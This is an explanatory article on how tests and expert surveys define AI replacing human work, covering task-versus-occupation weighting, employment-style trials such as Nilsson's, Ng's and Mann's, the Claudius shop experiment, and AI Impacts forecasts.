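# Tests for when AI could replace most human work, and how the criteria for success change

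## What a test of job replacement has to specify

A test of job replacement is a way to find out whether machines can do work that people are now paid to do. Economists, AI companies and forecasters have proposed many such tests. Some measure whether a machine can keep a job it has been given. Others compare its reports or drawings with those of professionals, time a robot as it sorts parcels, or survey experts on the year in which machines will outdo people at everything. The results often seem to contradict each other, and much of the contradiction comes from differing definitions. Two people who define replacement differently can watch the same machine do the same work, and one can correctly report that it has taken over most of an occupation while the other correctly reports that it has taken over none of it.

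### Tasks, occupations and labour as a whole

A task is one piece of work with a recognisable result, such as writing a quote or lifting a patient. An occupation is a set of tasks that employers hire one kind of worker to do, and a job is one person's post in it. Labour as a whole is everything people do for pay. A machine can do many tasks without fully replacing any occupation, because people still have to do the remaining tasks.

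The economist David Autor and his colleagues popularised this way of dividing up work in 2003. They found that American work moved away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998, and that nearly all of this shift happened within occupations, as Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) recount in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*. Because the work done under the same job title can change over time, a test that names an occupation also needs to specify a date.

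Researchers usually take their list of tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's public catalogue of occupations. The *Data Dictionary* (2026) lists 1,016 occupation titles, and the *Task Statements* file holds 18,838 tasks, an average of 18 or 19 per title. Each task belongs to exactly one occupation. Workers and occupational experts rate each task's relevance, importance and frequency, using a seven-step scale for frequency that runs from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". A task counts as core if at least 67% of respondents call it relevant and its average importance is 3 or more out of 5, and as supplemental otherwise.

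O*NET, for example, lists 33 tasks for nursing assistants, including turning bedridden patients, washing and dressing people who cannot do it themselves, emptying bedpans, recording vital signs and finding out whether a patient needs emotional support. About 1.44 million Americans did this work in 2024, and the median wage in 2025 was $20.32 an hour. "Record height or weight of patients" is one task on the list, and so is washing and dressing them, though the two are unlikely to take equal time. The catalogue's *Task Ratings* do not include the hours spent on each task.

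The list also has gaps. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from early 2025, argued that forecasters who promise AI that can do everything seldom describe what people do. One example is the support specialist at a software company, who learns the recurring faults on the job and has to judge when to call for help, and from whom. The essay's judgments about what AI could do at the time are dated, but this criticism is still fair. The catalogue also keeps growing. Its May 2026 edition included 328 new or revised tasks proposed for future surveys, such as adjusting a client's workout around an injury.

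### The five parts

Any test of job replacement has to specify a sample of work, a human to compare the machine with, a judge, a set of conditions and a threshold. Designers who don't state one of these still choose it implicitly.

Nobody can test 18,838 tasks, so test designers choose a sample, and they tend to choose tasks that are easy to set and mark. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched 43 benchmarks (standard problem sets for measuring AI) to US occupations. The problems clustered in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of American employment, so a high score on most of these benchmarks mainly measures programming ability. Management made up 1.4% of the problems and legal work 0.3%, although the researchers classed 88% of management tasks as digital. They classed only two of the benchmarks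 as physical work, which partly reflects their interest in software agents.

A test of whether AI is "better than a human" has to specify which human. A hospital filling a vacancy would compare the AI with the nursing assistant it would otherwise hire, who may be quite ordinary. Someone who claims that machines have overtaken a profession needs to compare them with an expert. A few people set the standard higher still. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has forecast a model that works "at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields". Using a profession's own exam does not solve the problem. In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that examiners design exams to tell people apart, and so leave untested whatever every person can do. No exam rewards the answer "I don't know", for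 instance, yet recognising the limits of one's knowledge matters a good deal at work. Davis wrote in the days of GPT-3, an early language model, and many of the machine failures he listed are out of date, but his point about exams does not depend on them.

The judge may be an examiner with an answer key, a professional who compares two pieces of work without knowing which is the machine's, or a customer who decides whether to pay. In a large group of studies, the judges read descriptions of tasks and estimate what a machine could do, without seeing one at work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a well-known 2017 study in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They then used nine ratings of skills such as persuasion and finger dexterity to extend those labels to 702 occupations. The resulting probabilities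 range from 0.003 to 0.99. They are forecasts, and their precision comes from the statistical model, since it was built on 70 yes-or-no judgements.

A test has to set conditions on price, speed and human help, and specify whether physical work counts. A robot that turns a patient safely but takes half an hour passes or fails depending on the time limit. Counting physical work changes the total against which the AI's share is measured. *GDPval* (2025), a test of professional tasks from the AI company OpenAI, classed an occupation as digital only if digital tasks made up more than 60% of it by weight. *Working with AI* (2025) labelled every task by whether it involves touching or moving people or objects, and kept the physical tasks in the total. A machine that does all desk work and nothing else would come close to doing all the work counted if the total covered only desk occupations, but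 would fall far short if it included nurses and roofers.

A test must set both how good each piece of work has to be and how many pieces have to be that good. In a government survey, 44% of nursing assistants said the consequences of an error in their job are extremely serious, so a success rate that is acceptable for restocking towels would be too low for lifting someone out of bed. The exact threshold also matters. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that moving an AI system from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy did.

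### One machine, five scores

Suppose a machine can do 60% of the tasks in every occupation. Someone who counts tasks will say it can do 60% of the work. Someone who counts the occupations it can do entirely will say 0%, since each still needs a person. Someone who counts the occupations in which it can do at least half of the tasks will say 100%.

Weighting can also change the figure. Suppose an economy has 80 care assistants, who earn $20 an hour, and 20 analysts, who earn $60, all working the same hours. Each occupation has ten tasks, and the machine can do six of them. Counted by tasks, the machine can do 60% of the work, and weighting the occupations by headcount or pay doesn't change that, because the share is the same in both. Weighting tasks by the time they take does change it. The care assistants' six tasks are quick ones, such as filling in charts, and take up 20% of their time,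 while the analysts' six take up 90% of theirs. Out of every 100 hours worked, the machine can do 16 of the care assistants' and 18 of the analysts', or 34% in all. If those hours are also weighted by wages, the figure is 50%, because an hour of everyone's work costs $2,800 and the machine can do $320 + $1,080 = $1,400 of it.

| What one counts | Score |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 60% |
| Occupations with every task done | 0% |
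| Occupations with at least half of the tasks done | 100% |
| Hours | 34% |
| Wages | 50% |

Real occupations show gaps of this size. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the share of tasks "exposed" to AI (those on which a language model could save a worker a good part of the time) with the share of working hours those tasks fill. For massage therapists, 44% of tasks but only 16% of hours were exposed, because exposed tasks such as keeping treatment records take up little of the day. For forest and conservation workers, the shares were 29% of tasks and about 4% of hours. For actuaries, 37% of tasks but 89% of hours were exposed, because their few exposed tasks, such as calculating premiums, fill most of the day. Weighting by time removed 11 of the 25 occupations at the top of a widely reported list of the most exposed, nine of them clerical or customer-service jobs.

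Those hours are estimates. The time a task takes in a day is its frequency multiplied by the length of one instance. The researchers had survey data on frequency but not length, so they used a language model to rank the tasks by length, comparing two at a time. They then solved for lengths that fit the ranking and added up to a seven-hour day. For 64% of occupations, no solution fit the whole ranking, so they dropped part of it. Workers in five occupations, ten or eleven in each, ranked the tasks in a broadly similar order (correlations of 0.50 to 0.66). This is decent support for the direction of the shifts, but rather less for a figure as exact as 89%.

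Some choices of weight hardly matter. In one replication of an earlier exposure study, *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* reports a correlation of 0.986 between scores with and without importance weights. The choice made a moderate difference for a single British civil service vacancy in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025). The researchers assumed that adverts tend to list duties roughly in order of importance, so they gave each duty less weight than the one above it. The vacancy's exposure was 0.433 with equal weights and 0.493 when each duty had half the weight of the one before.

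### Capability, cost and adoption

People often confuse three claims that need separate evidence: that machines could do certain work, that they could do it more cheaply than people, and that they have taken it over.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) states the cost condition exactly. Let a task take a person one hour, at wage w. The machine needs k/γ units of computing at price p, where k includes failed attempts and γ stands for the machine's efficiency, and a person then spends v hours checking and correcting the result. A firm hands the task over when

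pk/γ + wv ≤ w,

that is, when the computing costs no more than the wage left over after the checking, (1 − v)w. Say the check takes a quarter of an hour. At a wage of $20 the computing may cost up to $15, and at $60 it may cost up to $45. The same machine at the same price can therefore be worth using in one occupation and a waste of money in another. If the check takes as long as the task, even free computing saves nothing. Installing the system costs extra.

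Li and colleagues estimated how much work meets a standard of this kind. They examined 420 tasks that computer vision might do, across 263 occupations, and concluded that a firm acting alone could profitably automate work worth about 11% of the pay for those tasks. Most of that saving came from machines doing part of a task while a person did the rest. In their model, the share rose sharply when many firms used one system and split its development cost. The figures come from a calibrated model of one branch of AI, so the 11% should not be generalized far. However, the gap between what machines can do and what is worth automating probably exists for other kinds of AI too, and probably also depends on scale. A claim that machines are cheaper is therefore incomplete without the number of users sharing the cost.

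Adoption can be measured from usage records. Anthropic's measure, called observed exposure, is based on which of the tasks that language models could in theory speed up are ones people already use its chatbot Claude for at work, with more weight given to automated use. *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*, in The Decoder, reported that language models could in theory speed up 94% of computer and mathematical tasks, while observed exposure was 33%. Data on Claude use will miss work that people do with other companies' products. Both percentages also concern tasks that AI speeds up, which can happen without reducing the number of workers.

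None of these claims implies the next. Patients may prefer a human therapist to a cheaper and equally good machine. Adoption also doesn't require a machine that matches the worker because, as Davis observed, a new technology often changes the whole process so that nobody does the old task. Surveys of AI researchers use two terms, high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour, whose definitions combine capability and cost but omit adoption.

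### Where the disputes come from

A test of job replacement has to specify the unit of counting, the weights and the conditions. Suppose somebody predicts that machines will do most of a nursing assistant's work by 2030, and by then a machine can do 20 of the 33 tasks, including charting, giving reminders and delivering meal trays. The forecaster counts tasks, gets 61% and says the prediction was right. A critic counts hours and finds that people still do most of the washing and lifting. The hospital's accountant says that the machine costs more than the staff, and the union says that nobody has lost a job. All four agree on the facts, but the prediction didn't specify how to judge it, so each uses the criterion that suits their own conclusion.

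Changing a test later can be reasonable, for example to correct a sample that left out the tasks that fill most of the day. The same change can also be an instance of the AI effect, the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Outsiders can hardly tell which it is unless the designers wrote down all five parts beforehand and gave their reasons.

Even a written criterion can change if it depends on data that other people revise. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) lists new ratings of importance, relevance and frequency for the tasks of 205 occupations in the August 2026 release alone. If a criterion of "60% of tasks, weighted by importance" doesn't specify which O*NET release to use, the result could change from fail to pass even if no machine has improved.

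## Tests that give the machine a job to do

One way to find out whether a machine can do a job is to give it the job and see how well it does. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed such a test, which he named the employment test, in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* Several people have since proposed variants, but hardly anybody has run such a test, mostly because employing a machine that might fail is slow and expensive.

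### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, he argued that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things humans can do, and that these include the jobs people hold. Chatting is a small part of most jobs. Cohen's *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (2005), in the same issue of *AI Magazine*, reports that critics found the Turing test too behavioural, too focused on language and not grounded in the physical world. The employment test addresses the last two complaints, because jobs such as packing boxes or repairing small engines involve handling things. The first complaint still applies, but it isn't a defect in a test of job replacement, since employers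 also judge workers by what they do.

Nilsson's 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, used the same 22 example jobs as in 2005 and gave their source as America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs. The examples include financial examiner, paralegal, roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide, security guard, and marriage and family counsellor. Foresight Institute points out that the housekeeping cleaner's job alone includes the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. By a rough count, seven of the 22 are desk jobs, eight are mainly manual, and seven mostly involve dealing with people face to face. A machine that could do every desk job on the list and nothing else would score 7 out of 22, or 32%.

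Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. A fraction is more useful than a single pass or fail because it can rise gradually. But it gives every job the same weight. A machine that replaced every geographer would add as much to the score as one that replaced every retail salesperson, though there are far more retail salespeople. The passage that sets out the test also doesn't define "acceptably" or specify who would judge it.

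Nilsson expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He answered that humans do all of them, so human-level AI must at least be able to do the same. But humans do them collectively, and *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concedes that the standard is a bit unfair because probably no single person could qualify for a long list of jobs. It argues that many unusually skilled people could qualify for nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that a machine that learns faster and never sleeps could do so much sooner. The unfairness doesn't matter when judging whether machines could replace most human work, since employers need all of these jobs done, whoever does them.

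To make the test easier to run, MIRI suggested a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. That would take little work wherever an exam already exists. But Davis's objection to human exams applies here too, since examiners leave out whatever every candidate can do. A driving examiner assumes that the candidate will notice smoke coming from the load. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's robot college student test, which requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes as humans do and earn a degree, has a similar weakness. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* notes that language models can already pass degree-level exams without attending the classes. Passing those exams is weak evidence that they could do a graduate's job.

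Nilsson also relaxed his own criterion within the article. According to MIRI, he first required machines to perform the jobs, then required only that they be able to, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. The employment test thus became a test of capability rather than adoption. Nilsson expected adoption to follow, and predicted in *The Future of Work* that businesses would not hesitate to replace people with cheaper machines once machines could do any physical or mental task. Foresight Institute is more hopeful because of the law of comparative advantage, by which two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as their relative strengths differ. People might therefore still find work alongside machines that could do all 1,500 jobs. The law doesn't guarantee that this work would pay enough to live on.

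### One teachable machine or 1,500 special ones

Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that people can teach any of thousands of jobs, instead of a separate system for each (quoted in Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*). Such a system would start with a limited set of built-in abilities, including the ability to learn, and people would then train it. The idea goes back to Turing, whose "child programme" appears in Nilsson's slides as an early proposal for educating a machine.

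Adams and colleagues illustrate the difference with Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Moving Watson into call-centre support would have required engineers to reprogram much of it and people to score relevant data for it. They compare this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

The fraction of jobs that machines can do doesn't show whether one teachable machine learned them or a separate machine was built for each. Adams and colleagues warn that a long list of tasks is open to a "big switch statement", a simple program that checks which task has come up and starts the specialised program for it. A company could in principle pass the employment test with 1,500 special-purpose machines behind one switch. The test would then wrongly count the system as intelligent, but it would correctly show that machines could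 do the jobs on the list. If a new occupation appeared, a teachable machine could learn it, while the company with the special-purpose machines would have to pay for another engineering project.

Nobody seems to have run the employment test in full. A one-month trial in each of 1,500 jobs would add up to 125 years of work and require 1,500 employers willing to tolerate the machine's mistakes.

### Brooks's carer and planner

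In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks picked two jobs and worked through what each involves. In the first, a robot looks after an ageing man in his own home for ten or twenty years. In the second, a program that plans services has to design a hospital ward for dialysis, the treatment that cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Brooks asks the reader to pretend nobody has ever designed such a ward, so the program has no examples to copy. In both jobs, the machine has to do as well as a person could be expected to in similar circumstances.

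| Job | Duty | Ability it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Elder care | Decide whom to let into the house | Recognise relatives, regular helpers and strangers from partial cues, such as their clothes |
| Elder care | Pick things up off the floor | Know that a used tissue goes in the bin and a sock doesn't |
| Elder care | Understand Rodney as he starts to lose words | Work out what "the red thing over there" is from context, in any light |
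| Elder care | Help him out of bed and in the bathroom | Support a frail body safely, with split-second decisions about how to move |
| Elder care | Get him to do things for himself | Judge when pushing him is good for him and when it isn't |
| Elder care | Decide whether to tell his children that he wet the bed | Weigh his privacy against his health, and explain the decision |
| Ward planning | Lay out beds, doors and corridors | Foresee how patients, cleaners and new equipment will move, including in an emergency |
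| Ward planning | Plan the waiting room | Realise, without a hint from the client, that patients and relatives get bored in different ways |
| Ward planning | Set a policy for late patients | Predict how often bad travel days will delay several at once, and how long each can safely wait |
| Ward planning | Answer the client and the insurer | Give reasons for each choice, and resist cuts to the parts that matter most |

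The robot has to know one particular person very well. Brooks doubts that a large data set about many elderly people would teach it how Rodney talks around a word he can't remember. The robot also has to keep up with changes in the family. A grandchild who was a baby when it arrived may eventually become a doctor and expect the robot to talk to her as one.

These duties differ a lot in value. Brooks notes that people who can no longer get in and out of bed alone often have to leave home for managed care. A robot that only helped with this, twice a day, might delay the move for years, but it would score very low if the test counted duties.

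Brooks offers no metric for either job. He compares the tests to a doctorate, which nobody earns through a single multiple-choice test, and expects people to need many years to challenge and evaluate the machines. That makes his tests difficult to cheat on, but nobody could say exactly when a machine had passed, and by the end of a ten-year evaluation the robot would be ten years old. It appears that nobody has run either test in full. Early robots would need a human carer standing by in case they dropped somebody, so a care trial would cost more than ordinary care.

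A reader's comment under the essay raised another problem with the ward test. People often design entirely new things badly at first and improve them over time, so a program that got the first dialysis ward right on its first attempt would be doing better than people do. To apply Brooks's own standard, a judge would have to compare the program's plan with a human planner's first attempt. Both plans would cost money, and some faults would appear only after a hospital had built the ward and patients were using it.

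### Trials for a remote worker

A test that leaves out physical work can take only days. The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposed one, the Turing-AGI test, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, have it take calls, and give it feedback. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

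The candidate doesn't learn in advance what the work will be. Ng wants this secrecy because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to the published problems in ordinary benchmarks. The training period draws on Nilsson's idea of a teachable machine, and the 2011 version of Watson would have failed on the first day. The essay *Beyond the Turing Test* puts the question of whether an AI can hold down a job at the centre of the debate, and a multi-day trial suits that question.

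Ng doesn't specify how many jobs a machine has to do. He considers it reasonable to define AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and success in one call centre wouldn't demonstrate that. Judges would also set work of differing difficulty, so a machine might pass because its judge set easy work. A panel could reduce this problem by giving the same secret assignments to several machines and several professionals, but the organisers would have to pay all those people for days of work. Ng raised the possibility of a competition, but nobody seems to have held one.

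In the economic Turing test of Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, an employer hires an agent for a particular job for one or three months. If the employer decides to keep the agent and only then learns that it is a machine, the agent has passed for that role. Mann would say that "transformative AI" has arrived once machines pass for 50% of jobs, weighted by money, according to the summary *Economic Turing Test*. He prefers that term because AGI has too many competing definitions.

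Weighting by money favours well-paid work. The imaginary economy from the previous section has 80 care assistants who earn $20 an hour and 20 analysts who earn $60. A machine that passed as an analyst but not as a care assistant would cover 43% of all pay, but only 20% of the workers. If the analysts' pay then rose above $80, the machine would cross Mann's threshold without improving.

Because the employer doesn't know a machine is involved, prejudice against machines can't affect the decision. But this blind version only works for remote jobs, since nobody would mistake a present-day robot for a home health aide. Whoever ran the test would also have to deceive the employer, get past identity checks and pay for any damage. An employer who knew about the machine could still try it out, but the decision would then depend partly on the law and on how customers feel about machines. No published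 trial seems to have followed Mann's procedure.

### One call-centre job, three verdicts

Suppose a call centre is choosing between three machines for a job as an operator. Engineers spent a year building the first for this call centre. It handles calls well, but it can't learn a new product without their help. The second learns quickly and matches a skilled operator on almost every call, but on one call in 500 it promises a large refund that the company doesn't allow. The third also learns, makes no serious mistakes, and is about as good as an average operator.

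| Machine | Employment test | Turing-AGI test | Economic Turing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose system | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Fast learner with rare refund errors | Unclear | Probably pass | Probably fail |
| Steady average operator | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The special-purpose system does the job acceptably, so it counts toward Nilsson's fraction, though it isn't the kind of machine he wanted people to build. It fails Ng's test when the judge tries to teach it about an unfamiliar product. Mann's employer would have no reason to dismiss it as long as the products stayed the same.

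Whether the fast learner passes depends on how long the trial lasts. At 50 calls a day, a three-day test covers 150 calls, and the chance that the refund error never comes up is 0.998 to the power of 150, or about 74%. A three-month test, at 60 working days, covers 3,000 calls. The employer should expect about six forbidden refunds in that time, and the chance of seeing none is roughly 1 in 400. Ng's judge could improve the odds of catching the error by staging awkward calls, provided the judge thought of the right ones. Nilsson's criterion doesn't specify a trial length, so the result depends on how long someone observes the machine.

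The steady operator fails Ng's test only because Ng compares it with a skilled professional. An employer who would otherwise have hired an average person would keep the operator.

Even if a machine passed as a call-centre operator in all three tests, the result would count differently in each. In Nilsson's test it would be one job out of 1,500, or less than 0.1% of the total. In Mann's it would count in proportion to call-centre operators' share of all pay. Ng set no number of jobs, so this one might be enough to pass the whole test.

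### Machines in charge of real money and real shelves

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed judging a machine by the money it makes. The machine gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million within a few months by selling things online, which includes finding a product, dealing with manufacturers and running the advertising. The bank balance determines whether the machine passes, so nobody has to rate the quality of its work.

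But profit is a poor guide to whether a machine can do a job. Very few human shopkeepers multiply their money by ten in a few months, so a machine could fail Suleyman's test and still be a good shopkeeper. It could also pass by luck, since an agent that bet everything on one fair gamble with a tenfold payout would succeed one time in ten. To rule out luck, a tester would need many runs, with $100,000 at risk in each. Success might not scale either, because a thousand copies of the machine would compete for the same customers.

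Anthropic tried something similar with much less money in 2025. Its model Claude, under the name Claudius, managed a small vending shop in the company's office for about a month, while people did physical work such as restocking. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800. Claudius once told employees that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius", because the model made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. But it saw clear ways to fix most of them.

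This is the kind of verdict Mann's test requires, except that the employer had built the worker and knew it was a machine. It is also a single result from one shop, using a model that is now old. Anthropic continued the experiment with newer models, so the first month's loss is better used as a baseline than as a measure of what AI can do today.

At least one short trial of this kind has tested physical work. In 2023, the robot maker Sanctuary AI tested a robot with an upper body but no legs for a week at a store owned by the retailer Canadian Tire. According to New Atlas, Sanctuary claimed that the robot correctly performed 110 retail tasks, including packing, cleaning, labelling and folding. Sanctuary also uses teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, and the task count doesn't show how much of the work the robot did by itself or whether the store would have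 paid to keep it for a second week.

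## Survey definitions of full automation and the dates they produce

Testing a machine by employing it for months is slow and expensive, so most claims about when machines could do all human work come from asking experts. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of such surveys. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four waves since 2016, all of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The surveys describe full automation in two ways, and the resulting dates have always been decades apart.

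### Every task and every occupation

Some participants answer a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others answer a question about full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* quotes the survey's wording, under which an occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers".

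Both definitions include physical work and set a condition on cost, but neither requires adoption. In the third wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), participants were asked to consider what is feasible and ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror.

Machines that could do every task (HLMI) could also do every occupation (FAOL). For example, they could do all 33 of the tasks that O*NET lists for nursing assistants. They could also do any parts of the job missing from that list, such as deciding which patient to turn first or noticing that another has stopped eating, because those are tasks too. If anything, FAOL is the easier condition, since "every task" also covers things that nobody does for a living. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, and anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by some year should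 give FAOL at least a 50% chance by the same year.

### What the researchers answered

The surveyed researchers put FAOL much later.

| Wave | Participants | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

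The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) in the 2016 survey is based on the overall forecast of 120 years in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The median answer in that survey was 100 years, which would give 2116. For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2059, while later publications give 2060. The participant numbers are for each survey as a whole, and only some participants answered each question.

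AI Impacts published the newest wave of its survey in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, and that AI Impacts then removed respondents it had invited by mistake. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list.

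These dates come from fitted curves rather than simple medians. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some participants name the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, while others give probabilities for set numbers of years. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. A researcher who gives FAOL a 3% chance within 20 years and 20% within 50 has never named a 50% date, so the analysts estimate one from the curve. The 2098 date therefore probably depends more on the shape of the curve than the 2042 date does.

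Since 2022, researchers have shortened their forecasts of the time until HLMI and FAOL by roughly the same proportion. Measured from the date of each survey, FAOL was 3.8 times as far away as HLMI in 2022 (142 years against 37), 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024. The gap between the two shrank from 105 years to 56, but this is weak evidence that researchers are becoming more consistent, because the ratio did not fall.

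The date the public sees depends on who summarizes the survey. In 2022 AI Impacts left the answers about full automation of labor (FAOL) out of its headline forecast and admitted that this biased the result. VentureBeat's headline about the 2023 survey used the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which was an even chance that machines would outperform people at everything within about 20 years. The equivalent FAOL forecast was 93 years.

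### Explanations for the gap

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that different participants answered the two questions, so the results don't mean that any researcher contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs, and the difference in their answers most likely comes from the questions.

The format of a question can change the forecast date. In the 2022 wave, Grace (2022) reports, participants who named years put HLMI 29 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 46, a 17-year difference under the same definition. Format can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, though, because AI Impacts used both formats for both questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats full automation as an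 example of a framing effect. This is probably right, but it doesn't explain which part of the framing matters.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* points to two differences between the HLMI and FAOL questions apart from their definitions. One is that only the HLMI question tells participants to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, so someone who expects a war or a ban on AI research might give later dates for FAOL. The size of this effect can be roughly checked with the 2023 figures. Participants gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. They gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, which implies about 15% by 2047 if the probability rises in a straight line. For disruption to explain the whole difference, researchers would have to expect about a 70% chance of a major disruption within 24 years. The survey didn't measure that expectation directly,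 but the median researcher in the same wave gave only a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control, so such widespread pessimism about science seems unlikely.

The other difference is the order of the questions. Participants in the FAOL group first estimate when machines could take over occupations such as truck driver and surgeon, then consider all occupations together. Thinking about a surgeon may remind them how much a job involves. A researcher could test this by asking half of the FAOL group about all occupations first. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, so the only evidence for this explanation is that the order differs.

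A related explanation is that people picture different things when they read "task" and "occupation". A task sounds like it has a clear beginning and end, whereas an occupation brings to mind a person with colleagues, responsibilities and customers. Some indirect evidence suggests that "every task" doesn't make people think of the hardest tasks. In the 2023 wave, as VentureBeat reports, researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years. They expected HLMI in 24 years. Solving such a problem is a task that people have done, so machines that can do every task should be able to do it too. The researchers were apparently more cautious when they considered one difficult task than when they considered all tasks at once.

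Physical work alone doesn't explain the gap. The same researchers expected a machine to be able to wire a new house by 2040, which is before their date for HLMI and 76 years before their date for FAOL.

Some participants may also have answered as if the question were about adoption, despite the instructions, because "full automation of labour" sounds like a world in which nobody works. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether researchers really expect society to have machines that do everything better and then not use them for generations. If participants were thinking of adoption, their answers would be less strange, since laws and customers' preferences can delay it. But no published result shows how many read the question this way.

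The surveyors say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they don't know what accounts for the gap, and according to Portfolio, the reason was still unclear to them in the newest report. The most plausible explanation is that the order of the questions and the mental picture of a job both lead people to consider hard cases. If so, the HLMI date is probably earlier than the one researchers would give after thinking about real occupations. The FAOL date could still be too late, since long lists of difficult jobs may make people overlook how quickly one general system could learn many of them.

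AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against quoting a single median year. It pools the 2023 answers to both questions and estimates a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range represents what the surveyed researchers believe better than either date alone, but pooling doesn't remove the contradiction between their answers to the two questions.

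### A higher bar, for desk work only

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its own panel in April and May 2026. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. The survey's definition of AGI excludes mainly physical occupations. In every other occupation, the AI has to outperform a professional who is better than 90% of their colleagues.

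In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. This condition matters when comparing these dates with those of AI Impacts. A forecaster who held the experts' two median views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%), and the chance would reach 50% some years later.

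The panel's date is later than the HLMI date of 2042, which is odd because the panel's definition doesn't require a machine that can lay bricks or lift a patient. One likely reason is the panel's 90th-percentile bar, since the HLMI definition mentions only "human workers" and participants may imagine average ones. The panelists are also different people from the AI Impacts participants, and they answered more than a year after the latest wave of that survey.

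The 90% threshold is very high for a test of whether machines could replace most workers. A machine at the 80th percentile in every desk occupation would be better than four out of five people in those jobs, and employers might replace most of them if it were also cheap, but it wouldn't count as AGI. Machines that remained at the 85th percentile in even one occupation would also fall short, because the definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation.

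The panel expects narrower milestones much sooner. METR, a research organisation, measures how long a task takes a human expert and how often AI completes it. The median expert on the panel expects that by 2030 AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The superforecasters expect this by 2028 and members of the public by 2037. The median expert expects about 20 years to pass between AI that usually finishes a day's programming and AI that outperforms top professionals in every desk occupation.

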